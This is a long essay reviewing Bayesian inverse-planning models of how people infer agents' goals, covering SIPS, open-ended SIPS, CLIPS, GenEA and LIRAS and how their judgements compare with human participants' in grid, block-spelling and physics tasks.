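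SIPS starts by drawing a goal for each particle from the prior. When it observes a new action, it checks whether each particle's plan already covers that moment, and extends only the plans that don't by running the planner with a new budget. It therefore never has to plan much further ahead than the agent has got, which saves a lot of computation. In Doors, Keys and Gems, SIPS examined about 2,100 states per problem, while the standard version of the baseline processed 250,000 and still hadn't reached usable values.

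The program then multiplies each particle's weight by the probability that the particle's plan would produce what the observer saw. The model assumes slight noise in the agent's observed position, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a square. If a particle's plan puts the agent one square from its real position, its weight therefore falls by a factor of about 3,000 relative to a particle whose plan gets the position right.

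With penalties this large, a few particles soon hold nearly all the weight. When the effective number of particles falls below a quarter of the total, the program resamples them, copying the heavy ones and dropping most of the light ones. Copying adds no new goals or plans, so the program can also rejuvenate the particles by proposing changes to them. One kind of change gives a particle a new goal, usually one that looks close to the agent's present state, which can restore a gem that the program had dropped as a possible goal. The other kind replans from roughly where the particle's plan diverged from the agent's real path. The program uses a standard acceptance rule to choose which changes to keep, so that the particles still represent the posterior.

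In the failed attempt on the blue gem, SIPS rates blue as the most likely goal when the agent ignores the two keys it needs and turns towards the first door. This happens two time steps before the agent wastes its key, and blue remains the most likely goal afterwards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that rejuvenation is necessary for badly flawed or failed plans, but hard to tune. They use it, with 30 particles per goal, in their examples of such plans, but their main accuracy tests use ten particles per goal and no rejuvenation.

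### The pilot study

In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' pilot study, eight people saw ten paths through Doors, Keys and Gems. Four of the paths were optimal, and the other six contained a notable detour or failure. Across all ten, the correlation with people's average judgements was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the inverse reinforcement learning baseline, even though the researchers had given the baseline advance information about which states the agents would visit. In the scene with the forgotten key, the correlation was 0.99 for SIPS and 0.80 for the baseline.

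Eight participants (five, according to the paper's supplement) are too few to establish much. If half of all people were certain of blue at some judgement point and half were certain of yellow, the average of eight people's answers would typically be about 18 percentage points away from the true 50%. The real error was probably smaller, since participants could express doubt with sliders. Another limitation is that all the participants came from MIT and its surroundings.

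Noise in the human averages is unlikely to explain the gap between the models' scores of 0.89 and 0.51, because the researchers scored both models against the same averages. The choice of paths is a bigger concern, because the researchers designed most of them to include the kind of behaviour that their model handles and the baseline doesn't. Some of the baseline's low score may also come from its bias towards nearby gems, which is unrelated to mistakes. Chandra and colleagues cite this paper as showing that inverse planning predicts what people infer about agents who make mistakes. The pilot alone is weak evidence for that claim, but the later experiments by Alanqary and colleagues support it much better.

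### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Alanqary and colleagues extended the planner to allow three kinds of mistake. An agent with a mistaken goal temporarily aims for something similar to what it wants, such as a misspelling of the word. An agent with a mistaken plan hasn't looked far enough ahead. An agent that makes a mistaken action has a sound plan but accidentally does something else, such as dropping a block in the wrong place. In the model, goal and action mistakes each have a small probability at every step, while plan mistakes result from the limited search budget. The gem task has no goal mistakes because its goals are too simple to confuse.

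The researchers then made lesioned models, which are copies of the full model that each leave out one kind of mistake. If people allow for short-sighted planning, for example, the model that leaves it out should match them less well when an agent plans badly. The researchers also ran a Boltzmann model, which again needed a workaround. Eight blocks have about 400,000 possible arrangements, so they calculated values only for the states that appeared in the animations.

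Each task had 16 animations, divided into four sets. One set showed optimal behaviour, and the other three showed different mistakes. The 18 people in the gem task saw all 16 animations, but the 27 in the word task saw ten each, so on average about 17 people judged each word animation.

The full model matched people best overall in both tasks. In a workshop version of their paper, Alanqary and colleagues report correlations of 0.88 for Doors, Keys and Gems and 0.89 for Block Words. They fitted the models' settings separately to each animation.

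In one of the word animations, the agent is trying to spell "cower" but builds "cwoer", and "power" is also on the list of possible words. Participants identified "cower" as soon as all five letters were in the tower, but the Boltzmann model rated the two words equally likely until the agent had corrected its mistake and finished the word. Because W and O are the wrong way round, the agent has to take the tower apart to spell either word, so putting C on top brings it no closer to "cower". People recognise "cwoer" as a misspelling and can tell from the C that the intended word is "cower".

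The results for the separate kinds of mistake are more mixed:

| Task | What went wrong | Which models matched people best |
|---|---|---|
| Gems | The agent wasted its keys and could never reach the gem | The full model |
| Gems | The agent had to go back for a key | The full model |
| Gems | The agent took a few false steps | Models with only action mistakes, slightly ahead of the full model |
| Words | The agent misspelled the word | The full model |
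| Words | The agent put a block on top of one it would need | Other models, slightly ahead; the Boltzmann model also did well |
| Words | The agent picked up or dropped the wrong block | Other models, slightly ahead |

Alanqary and colleagues were surprised by how well the Boltzmann model did on planning mistakes in Block Words. They suggest that these mistakes were too short to distinguish the models. The agent had to undo only one or two actions, and a Boltzmann agent could easily have made a slip that small. Block Words therefore gives good evidence that people allow for misspellings, but little that they allow for short-sighted plans. Evidence for the latter comes mainly from the gem task, where a planning mistake can make the agent walk a long way or lose the gem.

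The word task gives stronger support for including action mistakes in a model. The model without them did worst on every set of animations in that task, although it still included bad planning and confused goals. In the gem task, it did much worse than the other models when the agent took false steps.

The full model's lead in the overall correlations is less impressive than it looks. Each lesioned model is essentially the full model with one kind of mistake turned off. Since the researchers chose each model's settings to fit people's answers, the full model should nearly always do at least as well as the lesioned ones. The overall correlations also depend on the mix of animations. If the animations had included more false steps and fewer wasted keys, the simpler models would have come closer to the full model and might have beaten it.

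### Do people plan like this?

The reviewers of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had doubts about the planner. One saw no reason to believe that it made decisions the way a human would, and pointed out that people's rules of thumb may be quite different from those in the planning literature. Another called the evaluation circular, because the researchers had generated flawed paths with their planner and then inferred the goals with a program that assumed the same planner. A third doubted that noisy A* was a good model of limited thinking, arguing that adding noise doesn't make the search find a rough plan any sooner and may trap it in endless loops.

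Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replied with new tests in which something other than their standard planner controlled the agent. In the most relevant test, five people from MIT each solved 15 gem problems and 15 word problems. Three quarters of the way through, the program's top guess at the person's goal was correct in 79% of the gem problems and 73% of the word problems, compared with 33% and 20% for random guessing. When the program's own planner had generated the behaviour, the figures were 73% and 87%, so the program was more accurate with people on the gem problems but less accurate on the word problems. For Boltzmann agents, the figures were 58% and 82%.

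Several reviewers raised their scores. One asked whether the five people had made any mistakes, since they might have planned almost perfectly in such simple puzzles. The published results don't settle this. According to the conference's meta-review of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' paper, the new tests addressed the concern only "to an extent".

These tests show that the program can handle people's plans. That is useful for an assistant, but it doesn't show that people plan by noisy A*. Human goal inference also depends on how observers expect other people to plan. An observer could be wrong about this, and a model built on the same wrong assumption would match that observer's judgements very well.

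An independent study by Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024), tested both planning and inference in the same 100 people. They played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target and can get it permanently stuck. Nine of the 23 puzzles were impossible, and players could press a button to say so. A few people saw that a puzzle was impossible before moving, but most started moving and gave up after about 15 steps on average, so they were acting before they had finished planning.

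The same people then watched another player and judged which of two targets the player was aiming for. Before seeing any moves, they mildly favoured targets the player could reach, choosing them 61% of the time. Once they had seen some moves, reachability made little difference. This agrees with the gem experiments, where people still thought the agent was pursuing a goal it had locked out of reach. A Bayesian model with a planner that plans as it acts also matched people's judgements well. But Zhang and colleagues used a different planner from noisy A*, and it took about 36 steps to give up on impossible puzzles, more than twice as many as people took.

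Human behaviour also supports the general idea of a limited planning budget. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) estimated how much computation each person seemed to be doing. Their models matched or outperformed Boltzmann models at inferring destinations from routes, working out what speakers meant and predicting people's chess moves. The estimated budgets also correlated with the chess players' skill.

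Noisy A* itself has less support, and its inventors have since replaced it. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) use a deterministic search with a fixed budget and put the noise back into the actions with a Boltzmann rule. Boltzmann rules are still common elsewhere. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) apply one to whole plans in a model of how people reason about someone building with blocks, and find that the model's answers align closely with human judgements.

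Allowing for mistakes also has a drawback, because it makes more goals compatible with the same behaviour. Rohin Shah, reviewing the 2020 paper in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, said that its account of mistakes "obviously isn't exactly correct" but was hopefully a step in the right direction. He was less sure that the method would work with many goals. When there are three gems or five words, usually only one explains a strange detour. With thousands of possible goals, several could explain it equally well, whether as a good plan for one goal or a bad plan for another.

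## How do people and models compare when the possible goals are not listed in advance?

When people infer which of three gems on a screen or five words on a list is the goal, they don't have to think of the possible goals themselves, as they usually do outside the laboratory. Someone who sees a neighbour carry a ladder outside, for example, has to think of clearing blocked gutters before judging how likely that goal is.

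Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, point out that people come close to the Bayesian ideal when they are given the candidate answers, but deviate from it systematically when they have to generate the candidates themselves. Bonawitz and Griffiths (2010), in *Deconfounding Hypothesis Generation and Evaluation in Bayesian Models*, tested generation and evaluation separately in an experiment with 40 students. The students had to work out why some blocks made others light up. The rule was that stronger blocks lit weaker ones. Half the students had first read a story in which teachers predicted the winners of a children's game from the children's height, which hints at a ranking. The hint made students more likely to come up with the rule, but made no difference to how they rated a supplied list of rules.

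Bonawitz and Griffiths also showed mathematically that people's answers can still look Bayesian if they apply Bayes' rule only to the hypotheses they happen to think of. But the prior that a modeller infers from those answers will be the plausibility of each hypothesis multiplied by the probability of thinking of it. The modeller may therefore conclude that people consider a goal improbable when it never occurred to them.

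In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran a version of Block Words without a list of possible goals. They told participants only that the agent was spelling an English word of three to eight letters, and participants typed in their guesses. Each scenario had nine to eleven blocks, which could spell from 145 to 807 words in the researchers' dictionary.

### Guess, weigh and discard

The 2024 model, open-ended SIPS, adds a source of guesses to Sequential Inverse Plan Search. After each action, the program goes through four steps:

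1. It draws N new words from a guessing program that completes partly built words.
2. It weights each new word by its prior probability and by how well it explains all the actions so far, then divides by the probability that the guessing program would produce it.
3. It multiplies the weight of each word kept from earlier by the probability of the latest action if the agent were spelling that word.
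4. It draws N words from the old and new ones together, favouring those with large weights, and merges any duplicates.

With N = 2, the program keeps at most two words after each action. But it draws two new guesses each time, so it could try up to 24 words over 12 actions.

The guessing program uses statistics about which letters follow which in English words. It first tries to complete the tower the agent just added to. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, the agent may have moved the block to reach the one underneath, so the program tries to build a word with the uncovered block. If that fails too, it picks a tower at random. This takes less than a millisecond when N is 2.

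Guessing a word without checking it against the agent's moves can give the wrong answer, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate with "pink". The agent puts I on top of N and K, and "pink" is an obvious guess. Then the agent puts T on top of P. The letters "ink" are still there, so a program that only completes words produces "pink" again. But an agent spelling "pink" needs P next and has no reason to cover it.

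Suppose T starts on top of R, P and D are free, and β is 1, the value Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use. An agent spelling "pink" could pick up P and finish in two moves. Picking up T instead wastes two moves, so if these are its only options, it does so with probability e⁻² / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.12. Once it holds T, putting it on P rather than on the table wastes two more, so the probability is again 0.12. An agent spelling "drink" has to move T to reach R. It picks up T with probability 0.88, and it can put T on P or on the table equally well, so each has probability 0.5. The two actions together have probability 0.014 under "pink" and 0.44 under "drink". If the two words were equally likely at the start, "pink" falls to about 3%, and the program will nearly always discard it in the fourth step.

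The guessing program can also find "drink" at this point. "TP" is rare in English words, so the program is likely to turn to the block that was under T. Adding R to "ink" gives "rink", and one more letter gives "drink".

The division in the second step corrects for words that are easy to guess, but the correction works fully only with many samples. Suppose "hump" and "chump" are equally plausible and explain the actions equally well, but the guessing program produces "hump" nine times out of ten. Each word should get a probability of 50%. With two samples, 81% of runs produce "hump" twice and so give "chump" no probability, and the average probability of "chump" is only 17%. The average rises to 30% with five samples and 48% with 50. A model with few samples is therefore biased towards words that are easy to guess, which is the bias Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expected to find in people.

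### Four kinds of scenario

The experiment had 100 participants from the United States, all fluent in English. Each watched 8 of the 16 scenarios, so 50 people saw each one. Participants could add and remove guesses whenever the animation paused. The researchers divided the probability equally among the words on a person's list. The comparison leaves out responses in which people never changed their guesses or never removed any.

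Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared open-ended SIPS with two alternatives. Exact inference weighs every word in the dictionary that the blocks can spell. Guessing alone uses the guessing program without checking its words against the agent's earlier actions. The four kinds of scenario were meant to pull these models apart:

| Condition | What happens | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up friendly | The agent stacks the word more or less in order | Little, since completing partial words is usually enough |
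| Irrational alternatives | Some natural completions stop making sense given the agent's moves | Inverse planning from guessing alone |
| Garden paths | The first moves suggest a wrong word but only prepare for the right one | Reasoning from guesses, which should fall for the wrong word, from exact inference, which shouldn't |
| Uncommon words | The agent spells a long or rare word, such as "wizard" or "banish" | Failing to think of a word from thinking it unlikely |

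In one scenario, the likely words include "make", "fake" and "take", and the agent puts M on top of F. An agent spelling "make" would need M for its own tower, and one spelling "fake" would leave F uncovered. People, exact inference and open-ended SIPS all moved towards "take", but guessing alone did not. This is direct evidence that people check their guesses against the agent's plan. Across the whole condition, both people and open-ended SIPS were considerably more accurate than guessing alone.

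The "chump" scenario is the clearest case of people failing to think of a word. The agent's moves make the more common words "jump" and "hump" look likely. Exact inference gives "chump" a noticeable probability after ten actions, even though its prior also makes the word less likely than the other two. Most people didn't type it until the twelfth and last action. An observer who had merely thought "chump" unlikely should have begun to consider it after ten actions. Open-ended SIPS with two samples and guessing alone both produced the word about as late as people did.

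Even the favourable scenarios occasionally require some memory of earlier moves. At one point while the agent is spelling "drains", guessing alone switches to words ending in P because of the latest tower, even though the agent has already put N on S.

### Small differences between the models

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues scored agreement using intersection over union (IoU), which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. They measured accuracy as the average probability given to the true word, and they also measured computing time on a laptop. The accuracy and times below are for the faster of two planner settings.

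| Model | IoU with people | Probability given to the true word | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended SIPS, 2 to 50 samples | 0.33–0.36 | 0.17–0.18 | 0.08–0.95 |
| Exact inference | 0.31 | 0.15 | 7.31 |
| Guessing alone, 2 to 50 samples | 0.30–0.32 | 0.14–0.15 | 0.003 or less |

Open-ended SIPS matched people best with N = 2 samples, at an IoU of about 0.35, but the differences are small. An IoU of 0.35 means that the model's distribution and people's share roughly 52% of their probability. Exact inference scored 0.31, which means about 47% is shared, only about five percentage points less. The advantage of two samples over larger numbers is even smaller, since the scores for 5 to 50 samples were all between 0.336 and 0.342.

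People matched each other better than any model matched them. When the researchers repeatedly split the participants into random halves, the agreement between halves was 0.44. This figure probably understates how well a perfect model could do. Each half contained at most 25 people per scenario, so both averages were noisy, while the models were compared with the less noisy average of all participants. The real gap between the best model and people is therefore probably larger than the measured 0.09.

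The researchers also fitted the models' settings to people's responses. They first adjusted the prior and the planner so that exact inference matched people's guesses as closely as possible within a reasonable computing time. They then adjusted the guessing program and the number of samples, N, to give open-ended SIPS the best fit. Because they used the same responses to choose N = 2 and to report its score, some of its small lead over other values could be luck. Exact inference was also fitted to people's responses, so the comparison wasn't simply biased against it. Its fitted prior may already partly reflect how easily people think of common words, as Bonawitz and Griffiths warned, which would bring it closer to the other models.

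The advantage of open-ended SIPS also depends on how it generates guesses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried four versions of the guessing program. One version, which starts from any tower at random, had an IoU of 0.294 with two samples, lower than exact inference, and 0.319 with 50. Another, which completes the latest tower but doesn't account for why the agent moved a block, had an IoU of 0.348 with two samples, nearly as good as the full version. A good match with two samples therefore requires guesses that are already close to people's. Checking the guesses against the agent's plan improves the match further, since the full version scored 0.303 with two samples when this check was left out.

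The two-sample model's lead in accuracy over exact inference is less secure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the model's accuracy as 0.153 in one table and 0.177 in another, apparently with the same settings, and the lower figure equals the score of exact inference. An approximation can be more accurate than exact inference because exact inference is only as good as its assumptions about words and agents, and the researchers picked these 16 scenarios by hand. The measure also favours models that concentrate probability on a few likely words, whereas exact inference spreads some of it over hundreds.

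The ranking of the models is more convincing than any one score. Open-ended SIPS also performed best when the researchers used correlation, distribution overlap or total variation distance. As they expected, it beat guessing alone most clearly in the scenarios with irrational alternatives, and exact inference especially in the friendly and garden-path scenarios.

### How much people vary and how many guesses they keep

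Averages hide how individuals differ, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also compared the variance in people's answers with the variance between runs of each model. Open-ended SIPS with two samples matched the human variance best. Guessing alone varied less than people did, and exact inference always gives the same answer.

This match is hard to interpret because the model's variance comes from repeated runs of one program, while the human variance comes from different people, some of whom played word games every day and others almost never. Differences in vocabulary and skill would add to the human variance even if each person reasoned without randomness.

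Open-ended SIPS also best explained how many guesses people kept on their lists. It removes words that no longer fit, so its list shrinks as the agent acts. Guessing alone removed words less effectively with the same number of samples, and exact inference keeps track of hundreds of words. The payment scheme probably encouraged short lists too, because it divided the reward for a correct word by the number of guesses.

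The researchers then asked which method would be worth the effort, by calculating each method's reward for accuracy and subtracting a penalty for every hypothesis it handled. Open-ended SIPS always did better than exact inference. Whether it did better than guessing alone depended on how much effort it takes to check a guess against the agent's plan. Guessing alone is better if the penalty for checking is very high, but checking is better over a wide range of penalties. In the scenarios with irrational alternatives, people earned more than any version of guessing alone, which suggests that they found the effort worthwhile. However, the researchers had to assume the penalties because they didn't measure participants' effort.

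### Garden paths and guesses that stick

The term "garden path" comes from research on reading. In the sentence "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped", most readers take "brought" as the main verb and get stuck at "tripped". The sentence means that the woman who was brought the sandwich tripped. Levy, Reali and Griffiths explained this difficulty in *Modeling the effects of memory on human online sentence processing* with a particle filter, the same kind of algorithm as SIPS. Each particle represents a possible reading of the sentence. By the middle of the sentence, the correct reading has a probability of only about 4%, so there is a 44% chance that none of 20 particles drawn at that point represents it. In their simulations with 20 particles, 83% of runs could still make sense of the sentence at "kitchen", but only 17% could at "tripped".

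Block Words can produce the same effect. In one garden-path scenario, the agent's early moves suggest "atom" and "custom", which both end in "tom". After eight actions, people still gave these words a lot of weight, and so did open-ended SIPS with two samples. Guessing alone switched to other words, because it bases its guesses on the latest moves and doesn't store earlier ones.

With larger values of N, open-ended SIPS mostly avoids these traps because it draws new guesses after every action, and with enough guesses it usually finds the right word. People held on to their guesses longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people don't look for new ideas after every action, and may decide when to look based on the situation.

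Research on reading gives a reason to doubt that a small number of hypotheses is the whole explanation. In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) varied the number of readings of a sentence that a language model tracked, from 1 to 1,000, and predicted how much garden-path sentences would slow people down. Tracking fewer readings increased the predicted delay, as expected, but it was still far shorter than people's, even when the correct reading was removed altogether. They conclude that people must also be doing something else, such as reanalysing the sentence. Reading times and typed guesses are different measures, so the same need not hold for goals. But stickiness in Block Words could also have other causes. For example, participants had to delete a guess to get rid of it, and some may not have bothered.

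Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer two more explanations for the gap between their model and people. The first is that the model takes every earlier action into account, while people may forget older ones, which would save effort but make them less accurate. The second is that the model's word frequencies come from ordinary text, and people may expect different words in a word game. To get the best fit, they already had to make the differences in frequency much smaller. If the setting they chose is defined in the usual way, a word 10,000 times as common as another in text counts as only ten times as likely. They suggest building the prior and the guessing program from people's own guesses instead. That would probably raise the score, but researchers would need new participants to show that the model had captured more than the habits of the people it was fitted to.

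The planner results also suggest that matching people's judgements and finding the right goal can require different models. A* search made the model more accurate when the model updated the agent's plan at every step, but it fitted people's judgements slightly worse than a simpler search that explores all nearby states. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this as a sign that people don't imagine another person's search in much detail when there are many possible goals.

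### Beyond a dictionary

When Block Words participants aren't given a list of goals, the task is open-ended for them, but the goals still all come from a dictionary. Zhi-Xuan's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, describes SIPS as scaling to hundreds of possible goals. Everyday goals are far more varied, and a modeller can't list them all or count how often they occur.

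The 2024 paper proposed language models as a more general source of guesses, and later work has taken up similar ideas. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) uses a language model to suggest a small pool of hypotheses and a particle filter to weigh them as evidence arrives, though it covers inductive reasoning in general rather than goals. *MindZero* (2026) trains a model to produce both hypotheses about a person's mental state and their probabilities, which avoids computationally intensive planning at the time of use. In robotics, *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) drops the fixed list of goals and has the robot ask a question when the answer should be worth the interruption. These systems address the engineering problem of finding candidate goals, which is separate from whether they generate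 the same goals as people and miss the same ones.

*Computational Models of Goal Inference in Open-Ended Domains* (Siegel, 2025), a Princeton senior thesis, addresses that question more directly. People predicted goals in a cooking task called Recipe-Graph, and their predictions correlated with those of Bayesian models. Other recent studies still list the possible goals in advance. Shah and colleagues model the builder's body and the physics of the blocks in much more detail, but their participants choose between two possible finished structures.

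Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, collected 394 goals that people invented for a game in which they launch a ball. One player wanted the ball to land in a crate after it bounced off at least one object, and another wanted it to land in a bin or touch every conveyor belt. The researchers turned each goal into a short program that scores a shot, so that a model can calculate which shots someone with that goal should prefer. They had the model infer goals from a supplied set and left the open-ended problem aside. The scoring programs can be combined in endless ways, so a model of how people guess such goals would need some way to come up with likely candidates, as partly spelled words suggest possible goals in Block Words.

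## Does the agreement hold with spoken instructions, physical bodies and language models?

In the tasks described so far, a single silent agent crosses a grid or stacks blocks that never fall over, and researchers write the puzzle's rules into the model by hand. Newer studies relax these limits. Some, like the earlier experiments, compare a model's answers with people's judgements, while others check only whether the model infers the true goal.

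### A request to a helper

In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) added a second player to Doors, Keys and Gems. A human wants one of four coloured gems, and a robot can help by fetching keys, unlocking doors and handing things over, but can't pick up gems. The human starts by making a request, such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" An observer watches the pair and judges which gem the human wants.

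Ying and colleagues treat the human and robot in this scene as one agent with one goal and one shared plan. They admit that this is peculiar, since nobody needs to announce a plan that everybody already knows. They defend it as a shortcut that lets an observer infer the goal without representing each mind separately. A complete model would be more complicated, because the observer would also have to consider what the robot believes the human wants and how the human chose words to suit a robot that doesn't know the goal at first.

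For each gem, the model works out a joint plan, with the usual Boltzmann noise in both players' actions. It then takes the best version of the plan and lists the steps worth mentioning to the robot, such as unlocking a door, leaving out ordinary moves. The model sets the probability that the human speaks at 0.95 if the list contains any steps and 0.05 if it is empty. The language model GPT-3 only calculates how probable the human's exact words are, given the list and seven examples of how people phrase such requests, and does not guess the goal.

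In one scene, the human can walk straight to the green gem. The red gem is near a locked red door, and the yellow and blue gems are near a locked blue door. Suppose GPT-3 gives the request about the blue door a probability of 0.02 if the list includes unlocking the blue door, 0.0002 if it includes unlocking the red one, and 0.001 if it is empty. The likelihood of the request is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 for yellow and for blue, 0.00019 for red and 0.00005 for green. With equal priors, yellow and blue get about 50% each before anyone has moved. In the experiment, people and the model favoured these two gems at this point.

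There are only four gems, with one joint plan for each, so the model can update these probabilities exactly, without sampling, as the players move. Its agreement with people is therefore evidence for inverse planning in general, but not for the idea that people infer goals by drawing only a few samples.

Ying and colleagues made 20 animations and showed ten to each of 120 people. Half the people saw the requests and half didn't. At four or five judgement points, participants selected all the gems that seemed likely. The model's probabilities correlated at 0.965 with the average judgements of people who saw the requests. When the model didn't use the requests, its probabilities correlated at 0.925 with the average judgements of people who hadn't seen them. The researchers chose the action noise level that gave the best match across both groups, but many other settings did nearly as well.

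The judgements of people who had seen the requests still had a correlation of 0.87 with those of a model that ignored them, because the players' movements eventually reveal the goal. At the first judgement point, people gave the true gem a 51% probability if they had seen the request and 23% if they hadn't. By the last one, the figures were 94% and 92%. Understanding the requests therefore helps the model mostly in the early part of each animation.

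A request often narrows the options to one or two gems, so many of the probabilities are close to 0, 0.5 or 1, and clear-cut cases like these tend to produce high correlations. The higher correlation with requests therefore doesn't mean that the model handles speech better than movement. Without a request, people were also more cautious than the model. In the scene with the blue door, they still thought green was possible after the robot had fetched the blue key, although the model had practically ruled it out.

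Because the model treats the players as Boltzmann agents, it has trouble with some ordinary imperfections in human behavior. Ying and colleagues noticed that its inferences could go wrong if, for example, the human stood still for a few extra steps.

### Working out how to help

In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) gave the robot a similar model, called CLIPS, to infer the human's goal and decide what to do. The human makes some moves and then asks for help, often vaguely. In one puzzle, the human asks for a red key when there are three, only one of which would help them reach the gem they seem to be heading for. In another, the human asks for one red key but will need two.

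CLIPS allows for incomplete requests by assuming that the human mentions only some of the steps worth mentioning. It also doesn't treat the robot's own behaviour as evidence about the goal. Otherwise, it might infer that the human wants a gem that requires no help just because the robot hasn't moved yet.

CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest average number of steps across the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the human is equally likely to want the blue gem or the green one. Unlocking one door lets the human reach either gem in 10 steps, while unlocking another puts blue 6 steps away and green 20. The averages are 10 and 13, so the robot unlocks the first door, although the second would be better if the human wanted blue. In a puzzle of this kind, both CLIPS and the human participants chose the door that kept both gems within reach.

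The researchers showed 30 gem puzzles to 100 people, so that 50 people judged each one. Participants selected the likely gems and then chose which keys the robot should pick up or which doors it should unlock. The study therefore measured both agreement with people and accuracy:

| Who or what made the judgement | Correlation with people on the goal | Correlation with people on how to help | Probability given to the true gem |
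|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| CLIPS using only the request | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| CLIPS using only the actions | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4V | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| People | – | – | 0.67 |

CLIPS matched the average judgement better than most individuals did. The median participant's correlation with the average was 0.85 for goals and 0.87 for help. But 97% of the keys and doors CLIPS chose were correct, compared with 83% of those people chose. A correlation of 0.96 is possible despite this difference because correlation measures whether two sets of answers rise and fall together, not whether they are equal.

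The model that used only the actions did much worse here than in the 2023 study. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed these puzzles so that the actions sometimes revealed little, and in some the human spoke before making any move. In the 2023 study, people watched almost the whole journey.

GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that can read images, did barely better than chance, which is 0.25 with four gems. It received only the last frame of each animation, while people saw all of it, and the researchers ran it once per puzzle. GPT-4V is now an old model, so its scores are little evidence of what language models can do today.

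Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested CLIPS on 25 problems in VirtualHome, a simulated household. In one, the human puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the robot has to work out that three of each are needed. On average, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63. The researchers collected no human judgements for these problems, so the result measures only accuracy. In both settings, CLIPS considered every possible goal instead of sampling, to avoid random variation.

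### Blocks that can fall

Block Words leaves out the two hands of a real builder and the chance that blocks will topple. Shah and colleagues studied scenes that include both, using a model called GenEA, which plans at three levels. It first chooses a symbolic action, such as picking up a block. Then it calculates how the hand would have to move, adding a little random error to the hand's final position. Finally, a physics engine like those in video games simulates what the blocks do next.

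GenEA assigns higher probability to plans that take less effort, measured by the kinetic energy of the movements. To infer a goal, it finds the most probable plan that begins with the observed action for each of the two finished structures, then compares the two plans. This is similar to Ramírez and Geffner's use of the best plan for each goal, though GenEA's plans include falling blocks.

In the experiment on goals, published in November 2026, 60 people saw five coloured blocks with someone's hand or hands picking up one or two of them. They used a slider to rate which of two finished structures the person was trying to build. In other trials, they saw the first and last arrangements and rated which of two first moves the person had made. GenEA's answers correlated at 0.88 with people's across both kinds of trial. That figure comes from only 17 different puzzles, about half of them about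 goals. The researchers excluded 23 of the 83 people they recruited for answering repeated puzzles inconsistently, under a rule they had registered in advance. Excluding them probably made the averages less noisy and the correlation higher.

Comparing GenEA with three rival models shows which of its parts matter. GenEA matched people significantly better than all three. One rival had the same planner but no physics engine. Another used simple rules, such as favouring the structure whose block positions were closest to the current ones. The third was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5, which the researchers accessed in February 2026 and gave the same kind of pictures. Shah and colleagues show the rivals' scores only in charts, without exact figures.

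Pairs of similar puzzles show why physics helps. In one puzzle, a black block leans on a yellow one and will fall upright into its final place if someone removes the yellow block. People and GenEA both slightly favoured the explanation that the builder had used one hand and let the black block fall into place. When the black block leaned too far to land upright, both strongly favoured two hands. A planner that ignores gravity has no basis for distinguishing these puzzles.

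The model also predicted how long people took to answer. People were faster when it gave one option much more probability than the other, with a correlation of −0.54. The model explained more of the variation in response times than people's own ratings did, so it seems to capture something about how hard each puzzle was as well as the answers people gave. Still, Shah and colleagues present GenEA as an account of what people work out, and leave open which procedure people use to do it.

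In each of two further experiments, 60 people judged plans instead of goals. GenEA's judgements correlated at 0.93 with people's judgements of whether a builder had used one hand or two, and at 0.91 with their judgements of how hard it would be to cross a row of platforms. People and GenEA both rated light wooden platforms as harder to cross than heavy stone ones, while the model without physics rated them the same. These results support the account of bodies and physics, but they don't test goal inference.

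### Language models that write the puzzle's rules

Researchers have to program the rules of each puzzle into all these models, whereas people can read the instructions. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents LIRAS, a system meant to automate this step. LIRAS gives the instructions to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model that can read text and images. Gemini writes a program describing the puzzle's rules and the agent's possible goals. It then identifies the contents of each square in each picture, and the system reconstructs the agent's moves from the changes. Finally, an ordinary inverse planning program calculates the probability of each listed possibility.

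The researchers made several versions of Doors, Keys and Gems that used the same animations with different rules. A door might need two keys, a key might open any number of doors of its colour, or a key might open only doors of a different colour. If a model's answers follow people's when only the written rule changes, it must be using the rule. Twenty people judged each version, and another 20 judged a game with two players. The correlations with their average judgements were:

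| Version | LIRAS | OpenAI o3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | One half of the people against the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key per door | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Key of a different colour | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Two players | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.73 |

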